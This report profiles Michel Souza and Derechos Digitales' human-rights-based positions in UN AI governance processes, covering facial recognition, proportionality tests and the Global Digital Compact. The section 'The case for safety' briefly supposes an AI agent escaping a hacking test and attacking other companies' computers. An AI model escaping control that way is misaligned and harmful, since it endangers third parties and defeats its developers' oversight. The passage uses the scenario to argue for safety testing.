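# Michel Souza on global AI governance from a Latin American civil society view

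## Michel Souza, Derechos Digitales and the UN talks on AI

Michel Roberto de Souza is a lawyer who spoke on artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations for Derechos Digitales, an independent non-profit that has defended human rights in digital settings in Latin America since 2005. He argued that governments should base AI regulation on human rights law. He also wanted civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business, to have a say wherever governments discuss the rules. His colleagues demand the same for the Global South, the UN's usual term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

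Souza directed the organisation's public policy work from 2021 or earlier until, most likely, August 2024. By July 2025 a lawyer with the same name and the same degrees was working as a Human Rights Officer at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). His name is on only a few texts on AI governance. His colleagues wrote many more, and as a UN official he speaks for another institution, so it matters who wrote each text.

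### From facial recognition to AI governance

Souza came to AI through surveillance cameras and consumer law. In 2021, as a lawyer at Idec, the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Defense, he wrote an academic article with Rafael Zanatta, the director of the research association Data Privacy Brasil. *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil* (Souza and Zanatta, 2021) divides the case against facial recognition into two arguments. The "endemic bias" argument is that the software makes more mistakes on faces that are not white, so authorities should stop using it until developers have fixed the errors. The "endemic oppression" argument, which the article takes from the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, is that better accuracy would not help, because people behave differently once they suspect that someone is watching, and the only remedy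 is a ban.

Brazilian campaigners at the time mostly cited bias and asked for regulation. Souza and Zanatta thought the debate could move towards a ban, but saw two obstacles. Talk of a public security crisis persisted in Brazil, and the federal executive held most of the power over economic regulation and privacy law.

By November 2021 Souza had changed jobs. The editors of Revista Sur, a human rights journal, introduced him as Derechos Digitales' director of public policy in the interview *Necesitamos más transparencia y debate sobre el uso de las tecnologías* (2021), the earliest dated use of that title. He described himself as a lawyer who deals with technology, human rights and litigation. He cited a survey by Al Sur, a consortium of 11 Latin American organisations, that found about 40 facial recognition projects in the region. He complained that nobody knows who builds the systems,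 how they work or which law permits them, and that officials see no need to hear the people whom the cameras will film because they treat the purchase as routine administration. He was already looking to the UN for support. He praised a recent report in which Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, had called for a moratorium on high-risk AI, and he mentioned an agreement on AI that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had just approved.

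Souza also continued his work on court cases, and on 14 February 2023 he and Zanatta gave a presentation to the public defenders of São Paulo, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer. Their slides, *Reconhecimento facial* (Souza and Zanatta, 2023), reviewed individual Brazilian disputes. ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in the city, had used passengers' biometric information for what amounted to a compulsory survey, and a first-instance court found an abuse of rights. Hapvida, a health insurer, had required a face scan before examinations. The consumer agency in the state of Amazonas ruled against the company, and its counterpart in Maranhão suspended the scans for autistic people.

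Derechos Digitales still listed Souza as public policies director in its annual report for 2023. Its *Memoria anual 2024* shows that he left between May and August 2024, probably in August. The report's layout separates the names of departing staff from their dates, but matching them in order gives August for Souza, which is also when Paloma Lara Castro seems to have taken over the post.

The UN official is very likely the same man, but this is an inference, because none of the biographies names both employers. The Michel Souza who wrote the 2021 article took a first degree in law at the State University of Maringá and then a master's and a doctorate in law at the University of São Paulo. He also had an LL.M. from Turin's International University College, where he studied comparative law and economics. *Defending Our Voice* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union's programme entry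 for a July 2025 panel, lists exactly those four degrees for "Michel Oliveira de Souza" of the UN human rights office.

The 2023 slides link Souza to Derechos Digitales by giving his full name, Michel Roberto Oliveira de Souza, next to an e-mail address at the organisation, and they cite the 2021 article as the presenters' own. ITU's *Michel Roberto Oliveira de Souza* (2026), a profile dated 16 June 2026, uses the same full name and places him in the UN human rights office's section on digital technology. The AI Standards Hub uses both the longer and the shorter form of the name for the same official within one entry. Two lawyers are unlikely to share this full name and the same four degrees, so the identification is very probable, and the sections that follow rely on it.

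### What Derechos Digitales does, and how the UN hears it

Derechos Digitales is based in Chile and works across Latin America, according to NIC.br's biography *María Paz Canales*. Canales, one of its founders, became its executive director in 2017. J. Carlos Lara and Jamila Venturini now co-direct it. Its first concerns were freedom of expression, privacy, and copyright and access to knowledge. In *Latin America in a Glimpse*, Venturini, Lara and colleagues recall that in 2005 the internet in the region was still more promise than reality, and that speaking of "digital rights" was ahead of its time.

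Its staff now come from more than ten countries and include lawyers, technologists, social scientists and communications specialists. They publish research and use it to try to change laws and company practice. *Memoria anual 2025* (Wahnish, 2026) reports that in a single year the organisation challenged a new intelligence law before Ecuador's Constitutional Court and made a submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, before the board restored a political poem from Argentina. Since 2019, the organisation has also coordinated a project on how Latin American governments use AI in employment, education, security and other fields. The project had produced ten case studies by the end of 2024.

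Derechos Digitales describes its funding sources in a chapter of its annual reports. One funder is Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that pays for research in developing countries. The centre supported *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024), the write-up of a workshop that Derechos Digitales and four partner groups held in Rio de Janeiro. Derechos Digitales also passes money on through a rapid response fund and a fund for digital rights in Latin America.

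Many non-governmental organisations take part in UN debates through consultative status, which the UN's Economic and Social Council grants. This status lets them attend certain meetings, submit written statements and sometimes speak. Derechos Digitales does not mention having it when describing itself and its networks in Wahnish's report, and the routes it is known to have used do not require it.

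The simplest way for Derechos Digitales to take part in UN talks is to answer a UN body's call for written evidence, as it did in March 2026 with *Contribution to the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights’ call* (2026), on the protection of human rights defenders. It also speaks at open consultations and runs its own sessions at UN events. Canales sat for three years on the advisory group that prepares the programme of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's yearly open meeting on internet policy. The organisation also works through coalitions, including the Association for Progressive Communications, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global Digital Rights Coalition. Coalitions matter for a group of this size because several UN processes run at once and each requires staff, travel money and visas.

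### Four UN processes

Souza and his colleagues wrote repeatedly about four processes. Civil society can speak in all four but does not vote, and none of them produces a treaty.

The earliest of their results on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021, according to the published text, *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022). A group of experts wrote the first version, dated 7 May 2020. In *Primera versión del proyecto de recomendación sobre la ética* (2020), UNESCO warned that this draft did not necessarily reflect the views of its member states. Outsiders had their chance to influence the wording in June and July 2020, when UNESCO held a consultation open to governments, companies, civil society and technical experts. The experts kept revising the draft until early September, and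 governments then negotiated the final text and adopted it at UNESCO's General Conference. Del Campo (2025), in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*, classes the Recommendation as non-binding ethical guidance, unlike the binding instruments of human rights law. A state that ignores it breaks no treaty, but campaigners can still press its government to follow a text that it helped to adopt.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its members were experts who served in a personal capacity and decided for themselves what to recommend. They published an interim report in December 2023, took outside comments on it, and published the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report is advisory, so its proposals could take effect only if governments adopted them elsewhere, most obviously in the agreement they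 were negotiating at the same time.

That agreement was the Global Digital Compact, which covers digital cooperation in general, including AI. Consultations began in 2023 and included "deep dives", meetings on a single theme at which states and others made short statements. Souza spoke at the one on AI and other emerging technologies on 25 May 2023. Governments drafted and negotiated the text in 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. States made commitments in the Compact, but Lara and Venturini complain in their foreword to Wahnish's report that its implementation still lacks binding tools. The Compact also led to a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Derechos Digitales published three coalition submissions before the meeting and made a statement there.

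The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, and led to the Internet Governance Forum. The forum is open to anyone and has national and regional versions, but it takes no decisions that bind states. In 2025 the UN reviewed the summit's results after twenty years, in a process known as WSIS+20. Governments again negotiated the outcome, while civil society commented on drafts, attended consultations and lobbied delegations.

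Derechos Digitales took part through the Global Digital Rights Coalition, with mixed results. Lara and Venturini say that two of their central demands were met, as states reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. They add that many of the more ambitious proposals were left out of the text. Their account comes from an interested party with little reason to understate its own success, so its admission about the omitted proposals is more credible than its praise for the outcome.

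What counts as influence depends on the process. A comment to UNESCO in the summer of 2020 went to experts who were still writing, while a statement at a deep dive in 2023 went to officials who had no draft yet, before governments had begun bargaining. When a phrase from a civil society statement later appears in a UN text, the resemblance alone does not prove that the phrase came from that statement, since dozens of organisations and several governments were asking for similar things.

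### Whose words

The May 2023 statement is the strongest evidence of Souza's own position. His name heads the text in *Global Digital Compact Deep Dive* (Souza, 2023), and Derechos Digitales published it under his byline as *Statement by Derechos Digitales at UN Global Digital Compact* (2023). But he spoke for his employer and said "we" throughout, so the statement records a position he was willing to defend in public, which may not be all he thought.

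Other texts need more careful attribution because Souza was not the only contributor. Hernández, Canales and Souza co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (2022), a study of national AI strategies, so its findings belong to all three. In the 2021 interview, the editors marked each answer with the speaker's initials. These show, for instance, that Venturini brought up the test of legality, necessity and proportionality that Souza used before the UN in 2023.

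The organisation's March 2024 submission lists no author. Souza was still director of public policy that month and may well have worked on it, but this report attributes it to the organisation alone. Jamila Venturini and Paloma Lara Castro delivered later statements, which this report attributes to them and the organisation.

On 8 July 2025, Souza spoke for the UN at a panel in Geneva on Global South participation. Derechos Digitales hosted the panel, and Lara Castro spoke for the organisation. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Defending Our Voice* (2025), Souza presented his view of participation as the perspective of the human rights office. Because an official speaks within a mandate, leaving out a demand he had made in 2023 would not show that he had dropped it, and any demand he repeated would also be his office's position.

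| Date | Text | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Column for Derechos Digitales | Souza's own |
| November 2021 | Interview with Revista Sur | Souza's own, in the answers under his initials |
| 1 April 2022 | Report on national AI strategies by Hernández and colleagues | Souza's own, jointly with two co-authors |
| 25 May 2023 | Statement by Souza at the Global Digital Compact deep dive | Souza's own, delivered for Derechos Digitales |
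| March 2024 | Written submission, no author named | The organisation's |
| 8 July 2025 | Panel in Geneva, transcript by Digital Watch | Spoken as a UN official |

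## Human rights law as the basis for governing AI

Souza began his address to the Global Digital Compact consultation on 25 May 2023 by saying that Latin American governments were increasingly using AI in sensitive public services without proper public debate or safeguards against abuse. People who needed social security, work, healthcare or access to justice had to deal with "actors widely unknown to them", he said. Facial recognition was also spreading in public spaces, allowing constant surveillance, often without transparency, oversight or public accountability. He pointed out that governments write the rules for these systems and also buy, build and run them.

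### The case studies behind the statement

Souza did not name a specific system and referred his audience to Derechos Digitales' published research. Mantilla and Camacho (2026) summarise that research for the Organization of American States' rapporteur on freedom of expression in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*. At least four of the case studies they cover date from 2021 or 2022, early enough for Souza to have drawn on them.

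One case concerns Brazil's National Employment System, the public job placement service. Under a 2020 agreement with Microsoft, the economy ministry added AI tools that matched workers to vacancies and grouped workers by ability, which the ministry wanted to use in planning training. It expected people to find work sooner and at lower cost. The researchers Bruno, Cardoso and Faltay found that workers did not seem to understand the rules and could not challenge their profiles or matches. They warned that the system could harm the people who struggle to find a job. They added that Microsoft could gain influence over employment policy and strategic data about the labour market, with no solid way to hold it to account.

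Most of this is about risk. Mantilla and Camacho do not report how many workers lost out through a bad match, so their study supports Souza's complaint about opacity better than a claim of widespread harm.

There is stronger evidence of actual exclusion from the emergency aid that Brazil paid during the pandemic. Dataprev, a state technology company, chose recipients automatically by cross-checking government databases. The programme reached 67.8 million people, and payments began two days after the registration app opened. But no human supervised the decisions, and people the software excluded had no administrative appeal, so some went to court. Applicants also had to confirm their identity electronically, for example by text message, although many Indigenous communities and quilombola communities (founded by people who escaped slavery) had poor mobile coverage.

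The researchers found no likely harm to privacy from PretorIA, a tool that helps Colombia's Constitutional Court search and preselect cases but cannot decide them. They complained only that the court had published little about how the tool works.

### What Souza asked for

Souza wanted the Compact to do five things:

1. Build on existing UN work, including Human Rights Council Resolution 48/4 and the High Commissioner's call for a moratorium and even a ban on some AI tools.
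2. Stress that states must respect human rights when they develop and deploy AI, with express mention of transparency, non-discrimination and diversity throughout a system's life.
3. Reinforce the technology sector's responsibility for human rights.
4. Incorporate human rights due diligence and human rights impact assessments, which are studies of whose rights a system may harm and how.
5. Make room for civil society in all international, regional and national discussions.

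He closed by calling for regulation based on human rights, because only regulation would give authorities the "coercive capacity" to deal with actual violations. The rules should respect the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality, and should oblige those responsible to assess a system's impact on human rights before they develop, buy or deploy it. He did not ask for a new treaty. He also worded his call for assessments fairly mildly, saying that provisions to make them mandatory "should be encouraged", taking regional contexts into account.

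### The UN texts he relied on

Souza merged two separate recommendations that Michelle Bachelet made as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021). She asked states to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and gave social scoring by governments as an example. For high-risk systems, she proposed a moratorium on sale and use until adequate safeguards exist. Such systems include remote facial recognition in public places, which she said states should suspend at least until authorities can show that it meets privacy standards and has no significant accuracy or discrimination problems.

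This report from Bachelet's office cites Derechos Digitales' submission on the spread of live facial recognition and on transparency in public procurement. When Souza quoted the report to the UN, he was therefore partly quoting his own organisation's work.

In 2021, the governments on the UN Human Rights Council adopted *Right to privacy in the digital age* (Resolution 48/4), which does not include the moratorium Bachelet called for. The resolution recalls that any interference with privacy should be legal, necessary and proportionate. It calls on states to ensure that facial recognition does not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, including of people at peaceful assemblies. It also encourages states and, where applicable, companies to carry out human rights due diligence on the AI systems they design, sell, obtain or operate.

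In a late 2021 column, published in English as Derechos Digitales' *Artificial intelligence 2021* (2022), Souza called the resolution an important step but wrote that many had expected it to back the moratorium more firmly. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) also welcomed the text and asked the Council to go further. The Council did request another report, and according to Geneva Internet Platform, the High Commissioner presented one in September 2022 on spyware, encryption and the monitoring of public spaces.

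For companies, Souza turned to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The UN human rights office runs the B-Tech Project to work out how the principles apply to technology firms. The project's main tool is due diligence, a continuing process in which a company or public body looks for harm it may cause, prevents or reduces it, and stops any use of AI that it cannot make safe for human rights. An impact assessment is one part of that process. Souza asked the technology sector to "respect and protect" rights, which goes slightly further than the principles, because they assign the duty to protect to states.

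Enforcement is the weak point of this approach, because the Guiding Principles are not a treaty and no international court can fine a company for ignoring them. But the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds the states that have joined it, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights explains that it obliges them to pass laws protecting people from private companies as well as from officials. This is why Souza emphasized regulation so strongly. His answer depends, however, on governments being willing to legislate and enforce, and in both Brazilian cases the government itself was running the system.

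### UNESCO's ethical impact assessment

Souza also cited the UNESCO Recommendation in support of impact assessments, although he had criticised this part of it in 2021. In paragraphs 50 to 53, UNESCO asks governments to introduce frameworks such as an "ethical impact assessment". The assessment should identify effects on human rights, especially those of marginalised people, and on labour rights and the environment. Developers should test potentially harmful systems broadly before putting them on the market, in real conditions if necessary. Governments should set an assessment procedure, particularly for public authorities, with outside review and, where appropriate, published results. In paragraph 57, UNESCO adds that authorities should ask whether using AI is appropriate, and should prohibit any use that would breach the state's human rights obligations.

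In his column for Derechos Digitales, Souza objected that UNESCO treats the study of human rights as one element of an ethical assessment. He thought the human rights assessment was the broader and deeper of the two, and it already had a place in international instruments. Drawing on the free-expression group Article 19, he wrote that ethical guidelines lack enforcement mechanisms. He still called UNESCO's Recommendation an important framework of values and principles, as long as states treated it as a complement to their existing obligations.

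Souza's use of the same text in 2023 is consistent with this, because UNESCO asks assessors to examine human rights. But a government could comply with the Recommendation by running an ethics exercise that treats rights as one topic among several, which is what he had worried about.

UNESCO's Recommendation does not bind states, but de Miranda and de Souza (neither of whom is Michel Souza) studied it during the negotiations and concluded in *Global regulatory instrument on artificial intelligence* (2022) that a text of this kind has indirect legal effects and lends legitimacy to organisations that defend human rights. Michel Souza gives a stronger reply, that human rights treaties bind their parties whatever the Recommendation's status. But the treaties do not set out a procedure for assessing AI, so national law would have to make the assessment compulsory.

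### Facial recognition in a public square

Lawyers use the test of legality, necessity and proportionality to decide whether a state may limit a right such as privacy. Jamila Venturini, in comments published by the US digital rights group EFF, says Derechos Digitales uses it to analyse government AI systems. The test could apply, for example, to a city's plan to install cameras in its main square and compare every passing face with a list of wanted people.

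The city first needs a legal basis. Under the standard Bachelet describes, a law must specify in detail the circumstances in which the state may interfere with privacy. For the cameras, that would mean rules on who can be put on the list, how long the police may keep the images and who may search them. A mayor's announcement or a purchase contract would not be enough.

The next test is necessity. Finding fugitives is a legitimate aim, but the city must show that the cameras can achieve it and that no less intrusive method would work as well. A hypothetical example shows why this is hard. If 50,000 people cross the square in a day, five of them are wanted, and the software recognises four of the five but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, the police would stop about 50 innocent people to find four fugitives. Only about 7 per cent of the alarms would be correct, and the police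 might have found the same four people by ordinary investigation.

Even a system that works has to be proportionate, meaning that it must not restrict rights more than its aim justifies. The cameras would scan all 50,000 people, including anyone on the way to a demonstration, and the city would have to consider their effect together with that of the surveillance it already has. On these facts, the plan probably fails the test. A search for one dangerous suspect, for a few hours and with a judge's permission, would have a better chance of passing. The "endemic oppression" argument in Souza's 2021 article with Zanatta always leads to a ban, whereas a proportionality test can lead to one only after someone has weighed the case.

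One objection to that weighing is that human rights law is too broad to guide anyone. It sets no maximum error rate, and two honest assessors could disagree about the square. Bachelet's answer is specific rules for each sector, with stricter requirements where the risk to rights is higher. This leaves less room for disagreement, but legislators still have to choose the thresholds because the treaties don't set them.

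An impact assessment supplies the facts that the test needs, and Souza wanted it done before the purchase. The city could begin with the scoping questions in UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), which cover the project itself, its proportionality, who is responsible for it and which outside groups take part. It would then:

- identify the people most exposed, such as street vendors who spend all day in the square, protesters, and groups whose faces the software recognises less well;
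- consult them and independent experts;
- test the error rates and decide whether any safeguard would reduce the harm enough;
- publish the results, and drop the plan if the harm remains too great.

If the project went ahead, the city would have to keep monitoring the system and have a contract that lets outsiders audit the software. Without these safeguards, a project can end as one did in Buenos Aires, where the city government announced a facial recognition system for finding fugitives, the Argentine group ODIA sued, and the case led to an order to disconnect it. Tomás Pomar of ODIA, writing for EFF, cites the lack of transparency as a key reason and adds that the manufacturer refused to show the datasets even after the ruling. A city that assesses its own project has an interest in approving it, so outside review matters as much as the questionnaire.

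The Buenos Aires ruling came only after the city had put the system into use, and the UN is no faster. The Human Rights Council requested Bachelet's report in 2019, and she delivered it in September 2021, three sessions late. Moratoriums and prior assessments are meant to address this problem by making the buyer wait while the law catches up. But the Council never adopted the moratorium, so any delay depends on national governments and courts.

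### The five demands and the adopted Compact

The Compact that states adopted in September 2024 met several of Souza's demands in general terms and left out the most restrictive one.

| What Souza asked for | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|
| Build on Resolution 48/4 and the call for a moratorium and bans | No moratorium or ban on any use of AI; a commitment that laws on surveillance technology will comply with international law |
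| Stress state duties throughout the life of AI systems | A commitment to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies, and to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI |
| Reinforce the responsibility of technology companies | A call on the private sector to apply the UN Guiding Principles |
| Incorporate impact assessments and due diligence | A state commitment to safeguards that include due diligence; a call on technology companies to carry out due diligence and impact assessments |
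| Include civil society in all discussions | A Global Dialogue on AI Governance with governments and other stakeholders |

The Compact's strongest language on human rights is in its general chapter on the digital space. In the chapter on AI, states favour a "risk-based" approach and mention international law more briefly. This fits a wider pattern. CELE (2025), a centre for the study of free expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, mapped AI rules around the world and found that most initiatives centre on risk and that human rights usually come second.

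The largest gap is that states did not commit to a human rights impact assessment before public authorities adopt technology, such as when a ministry buys a job-matching tool or a city installs cameras, although they call on companies to assess the impact of their technology. States did promise to bring national laws on digital technology into line with human rights law, and campaigners can use that promise to argue for such a requirement in their own countries.

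The UN Human Rights Council had already encouraged states to carry out due diligence on AI in a 2021 resolution, and Souza was asking states to build on it. The passage on due diligence is therefore not evidence of Souza's influence either.

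## The dispute over safety, innovation and corporate power

Human rights law competes with two other approaches to AI policy. One prioritizes safety, mainly preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control over advanced models. The other prioritizes innovation and treats slow adoption as the main danger. Souza does not argue against AI safety by name in any of his known signed texts. On corporate power, he said little in 2023 beyond that technology companies have a duty to respect human rights. No other signed text of his on either subject has been found.

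His organisation, Derechos Digitales, said much more in its unsigned comments on the interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, which it sent to the UN advisory body on AI on 29 March 2024 (Derechos Digitales, 2024). Jamila Venturini, the organisation's co-director, developed several of the same points on 21 May in *Derechos Digitales' comments to the AIAB regional consultation* (Venturini, 2024).

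### "AI for good", risks and trade-offs

Derechos Digitales thought the interim report's chapter on opportunities could lead readers to believe that technology solves social and political problems by itself. It asked the advisory body to delete a box from that chapter, stop citing anecdotes about beneficial uses and drop the idea of "AI for good". It wrote that governments had already committed serious abuses with AI in public services, so the same standards should apply whatever a project's stated purpose. The organisation also argued that the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 goals for 2030 on issues such as poverty and health, depend on political will and not on AI. It said governments should ask whether spending on AI is necessary and proportionate, because the money may come out of welfare programmes.

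This is a good argument against exempting well-meant projects from scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the benefits are only anecdotal. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI cites a free database of more than 200 million AI-predicted protein structures, which over two million scientists in more than 190 countries have used. Its benefits depend much less on local politics than those of an automated welfare system.

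Derechos Digitales also wanted the advisory body to stop listing risks and inventing categories for them. It argued that such lists are usually incomplete and that they separate "technical" risks from "human" ones when the two are connected. Facial recognition fails on some people's faces partly because of the data developers used, which reflect older inequalities. The organisation proposed looking instead at effects on four groups of rights: civil and political, social and economic, cultural, and environmental. These are also categories, but human rights carry legal duties.

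Venturini asked the advisory body to remove any idea of "trade-offs" between fundamental rights and to use the test of legality, necessity and proportionality as the Inter-American human rights system has developed it. Suppose a benefits agency wants to scan applicants' faces to reduce fraud. If officials treat this as a trade-off, they compare the money saved with the privacy lost, and a large enough saving justifies the scan. Under the test, they must reject the scan if an identity card would work equally well, however much money the scan would save. Proportionality still involves weighing interests, but the state must first show that the measure is lawful and necessary.

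In its last complaint about method, Derechos Digitales asked scientific bodies to go "beyond exercises of futurology" and start from existing evidence of how AI affects different regions and rights. It pointed out that most research on AI's human rights impact comes from outside universities, often from civil society. Derechos Digitales produces such research and would gain from the change, but a panel that read only academic journals would miss much of the Latin American evidence.

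### What a low error rate can hide

Derechos Digitales warned that a system with an error rate below 1 per cent can still do harm when a government uses it on a massive scale. If an agency automated benefit decisions for 20 million applicants and got 0.9 per cent of them wrong, 180,000 people would be affected. If they all appealed, 100 caseworkers each reviewing ten appeals a day would need 180 working days to finish, and some people could wait that long for money they need for food.

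The average can also hide who suffers from the mistakes. If one million of the applicants live in remote areas and receive half of the wrong decisions, their error rate is 9 per cent, while the rate for everyone else is below 0.5 per cent. The company selling the system could still truthfully advertise 99.1 per cent accuracy.

The agency might still be right to use the system. Officials deciding the same cases by hand might get 3 per cent wrong, or 600,000 cases. The organisation did not discuss that comparison. An agency would need to know both error rates, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how quickly people can get it corrected.

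### Taxes, supply chains and development banks

Derechos Digitales described a world economy in which some countries enjoy AI applications while others get electronic waste, predatory mining that sometimes uses child labour, and insecure work such as labelling data. It did not believe that training and better access to technology would be enough to correct this. Its remedies were meant to give governments more power over companies:

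- Countries should be able to tax AI companies, apply competition law to them and impose extra duties on them.
- Labour and environmental law should cover the whole supply chain, with the UN helping countries to obtain information that they cannot trace from home.
- The UN could also tell governments when another country has judged a system unsuitable because of its effect on human rights.
- Trade agreements should not limit countries' freedom to make such policies.

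The submission gives no example of a harmful trade agreement. One possibility is a clause that stops governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, which could prevent a regulator from auditing the software that decides benefit claims. The organisation lists powers that states should keep but does not set out a detailed programme. It does not propose a tax rate or explain how a small country would enforce competition law against a foreign company.

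Venturini also addressed the power of institutions that fund AI projects. She said that several worrying systems in Latin America resulted from international cooperation, including remote facial recognition in public spaces and predictive tools in welfare programmes. She wanted a human rights impact assessment before any such support, with strict transparency rules for the funder and similar duties for the recipient state. She also wanted a global body to oversee how development banks, aid agencies and the UN itself use and support AI. She did not name a bank or project in her statement, so her claim is hard to check. But the remedy is practical, because a lender can attach conditions to a loan before anyone installs the system.

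Other sources support the complaint about concentrated power. Smart (2025) reports in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* that most AI systems used in Latin America come from abroad. He also reports that 109 of the world's foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, originated in the United States in 2023, compared with 20 in China. In May 2024 the Association for Progressive Communications, in its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), also asked the advisory body for specific measures against the concentration of data, computing capacity and money.

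Derechos Digitales, which by then had consultative status at the UN, returned to the subject with APC in November 2025 in *EMRTD study on "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights and the Right to Development"*. The two organisations argued that companies cannot regulate themselves adequately, because voluntary promises lack enforcement and compete with the search for profit. As an example, they pointed out that many technology companies have promised to become carbon neutral or environmentally responsible by 2030, yet are rapidly building data centres that need huge amounts of water. They cited an estimate that AI could require between 4.2 and 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide by 2027.

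### The case for safety

The strongest argument for a separate safety policy is that some harm comes from a model's own behavior, regardless of where people use it. For example, while a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, the agent could break out of the test and attack another company's computers. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it would develop.

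A Latin American ministry could not foresee this harm by assessing its own plan to buy an AI system, because the harm would occur before anyone bought or used the model. Only the developer, or an outsider with access to the developer's systems, could test for it.

The possibility of such accidents is also a reason not to dismiss future risks as futurology. The advisory body warned that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge. It suggested that the prospect of uncontrollable AI could be a reason to consider a stronger international institution. A scientific body that studied only documented harm would have little reason to prepare for new kinds of accidents.

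### The case for innovation

Delay can also hurt people. Brazil's automated emergency aid wrongly excluded some applicants, but it started paying within days. If officials had reviewed every case first, many families would have waited longer. AI could also have much wider benefits. The advisory body cites a study by Ricardo Vinuesa and others, which found that AI could help with 134 (79 per cent) of the Sustainable Development Goal targets but could hinder 59.

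The advisory body also surveyed more than 120 experts in August 2024. Forty-six per cent thought AI was likely to have a major positive effect on the goals within three years in high- and upper-middle-income countries, compared with 21 per cent for poorer countries. Brazil, Colombia and Argentina are upper-middle-income countries, so the lower figure applies to countries such as Bolivia and Honduras rather than to Latin America as a whole.

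Some representatives of the Global South make a related argument. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" and warns that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign systems, including ones trained on their own national data. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, wants these countries to be able to build and govern AI, which is different from asking them to regulate less.

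Businesses also object to rules that differ from country to country. A start-up in Lima that wants to sell in Chile, Colombia and Brazil may have to meet four sets of requirements, while a multinational can afford lawyers in each country. These differences can therefore protect the large companies whose power Derechos Digitales wants to limit, a problem its submission does not address.

However, the advisory body's own survey suggests that this obstacle is smaller than others. Experts rated 13 barriers to using AI for growth and development in poorer countries on a scale from 1 to 5. The lack of international governance, compatible rules and standards came last, at 3.71. Poor infrastructure scored 4.46 and lack of computing power 4.44, and harmonised law would not in itself solve either problem.

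### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about which harms deserve attention first. In May 2024 the advisory body polled 348 AI experts about their concerns for the following 18 months. Of these, 74 per cent were concerned or very concerned about inequality, such as the concentration of wealth and power, and 67 per cent about discrimination. Fewer than half said the same about AI systems acting in unintended ways. The results supported the priorities of Derechos Digitales at the time, but the poll measured opinions, and the period it covered ended in late 2025.

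Smart argues that such assessments lack a human rights perspective because they put harms under vague headings such as "societal implications". The criticism applies more to the headings than to the poll, in which experts also rated their concern about human rights violations.

A government with few specialists has practical reasons to start with the harm it can prevent. It can check its own welfare software, but it lacks both the access and the equipment to test the most advanced foreign models. This approach makes sense provided that someone else tests those models for safety and shares the results.

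Covering both kinds of harm in one framework is less difficult than the rhetoric suggests. Derechos Digitales asked for impact assessments throughout a system's life, including its development, so an assessment could require a company to test its agents for dangerous conduct. APC combined the two approaches more openly. It based its proposals on human rights standards, but also said that safety must take precedence over profit and asked institutions to foresee long-term developments and halt work that passed a set threshold of risk.

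ITU's *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights* announces a panel that was expected to discuss "AI Safety" together with measures to reduce harm that AI systems have already caused. Human rights law can supply the duty to prevent harm, but it does not provide methods for finding out whether an agent will escape from a test, so a combined framework would still need technical safety research.

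The hardest question is whether small states gain from making their own rules. Derechos Digitales opposed the goal of legal interoperability, or making different countries' laws compatible, because it feared that governments would settle on weak rules that everyone could accept. It asked the advisory body to remove the idea until its implications were clearer. The advisory body thought instead that countries that act alone may weaken their safeguards to compete with one another, and that cooperation can prevent this.

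Both fears are reasonable, and which one comes true depends on what the countries agree. If a treaty required every country to audit facial recognition, Chile could still ban it in public spaces. If the treaty required Chile to admit any system that had passed an audit elsewhere, the ban would be illegal. Derechos Digitales wanted protection against the second kind of agreement, but its proposals need something like the first. It asked for global criteria to check whether products comply with human rights law and for ways to keep non-compliant products from circulating. It also wanted national policy to be free from "any international imposition", which is hard to reconcile with these proposals unless human rights law is an exception.

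The freedom to set national AI rules is also less valuable to a country that lacks the power or capacity to exercise it. The advisory body observes that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use their models than most countries acting alone. Losing one small market may matter little to such a company. Smart found that legislators in Argentina introduced at least 14 AI bills between August 2023 and December 2024, but that many of the bills copied foreign texts without adapting them and that enforcement was generally weak. This evidence suggests that small states would do best with a common minimum standard that leaves them free to adopt stricter rules.

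### What the advisory body accepted

The advisory body released its final report on 19 September 2024 (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). It had received more than 250 written submissions, so a match between the report and a request from Derechos Digitales is weak evidence that the organisation influenced the report.

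| What Derechos Digitales asked for | What the final report contains |
|---|---|
| Human rights law as the main basis | Accepted in principle: human rights "must be at the centre of AI governance" |
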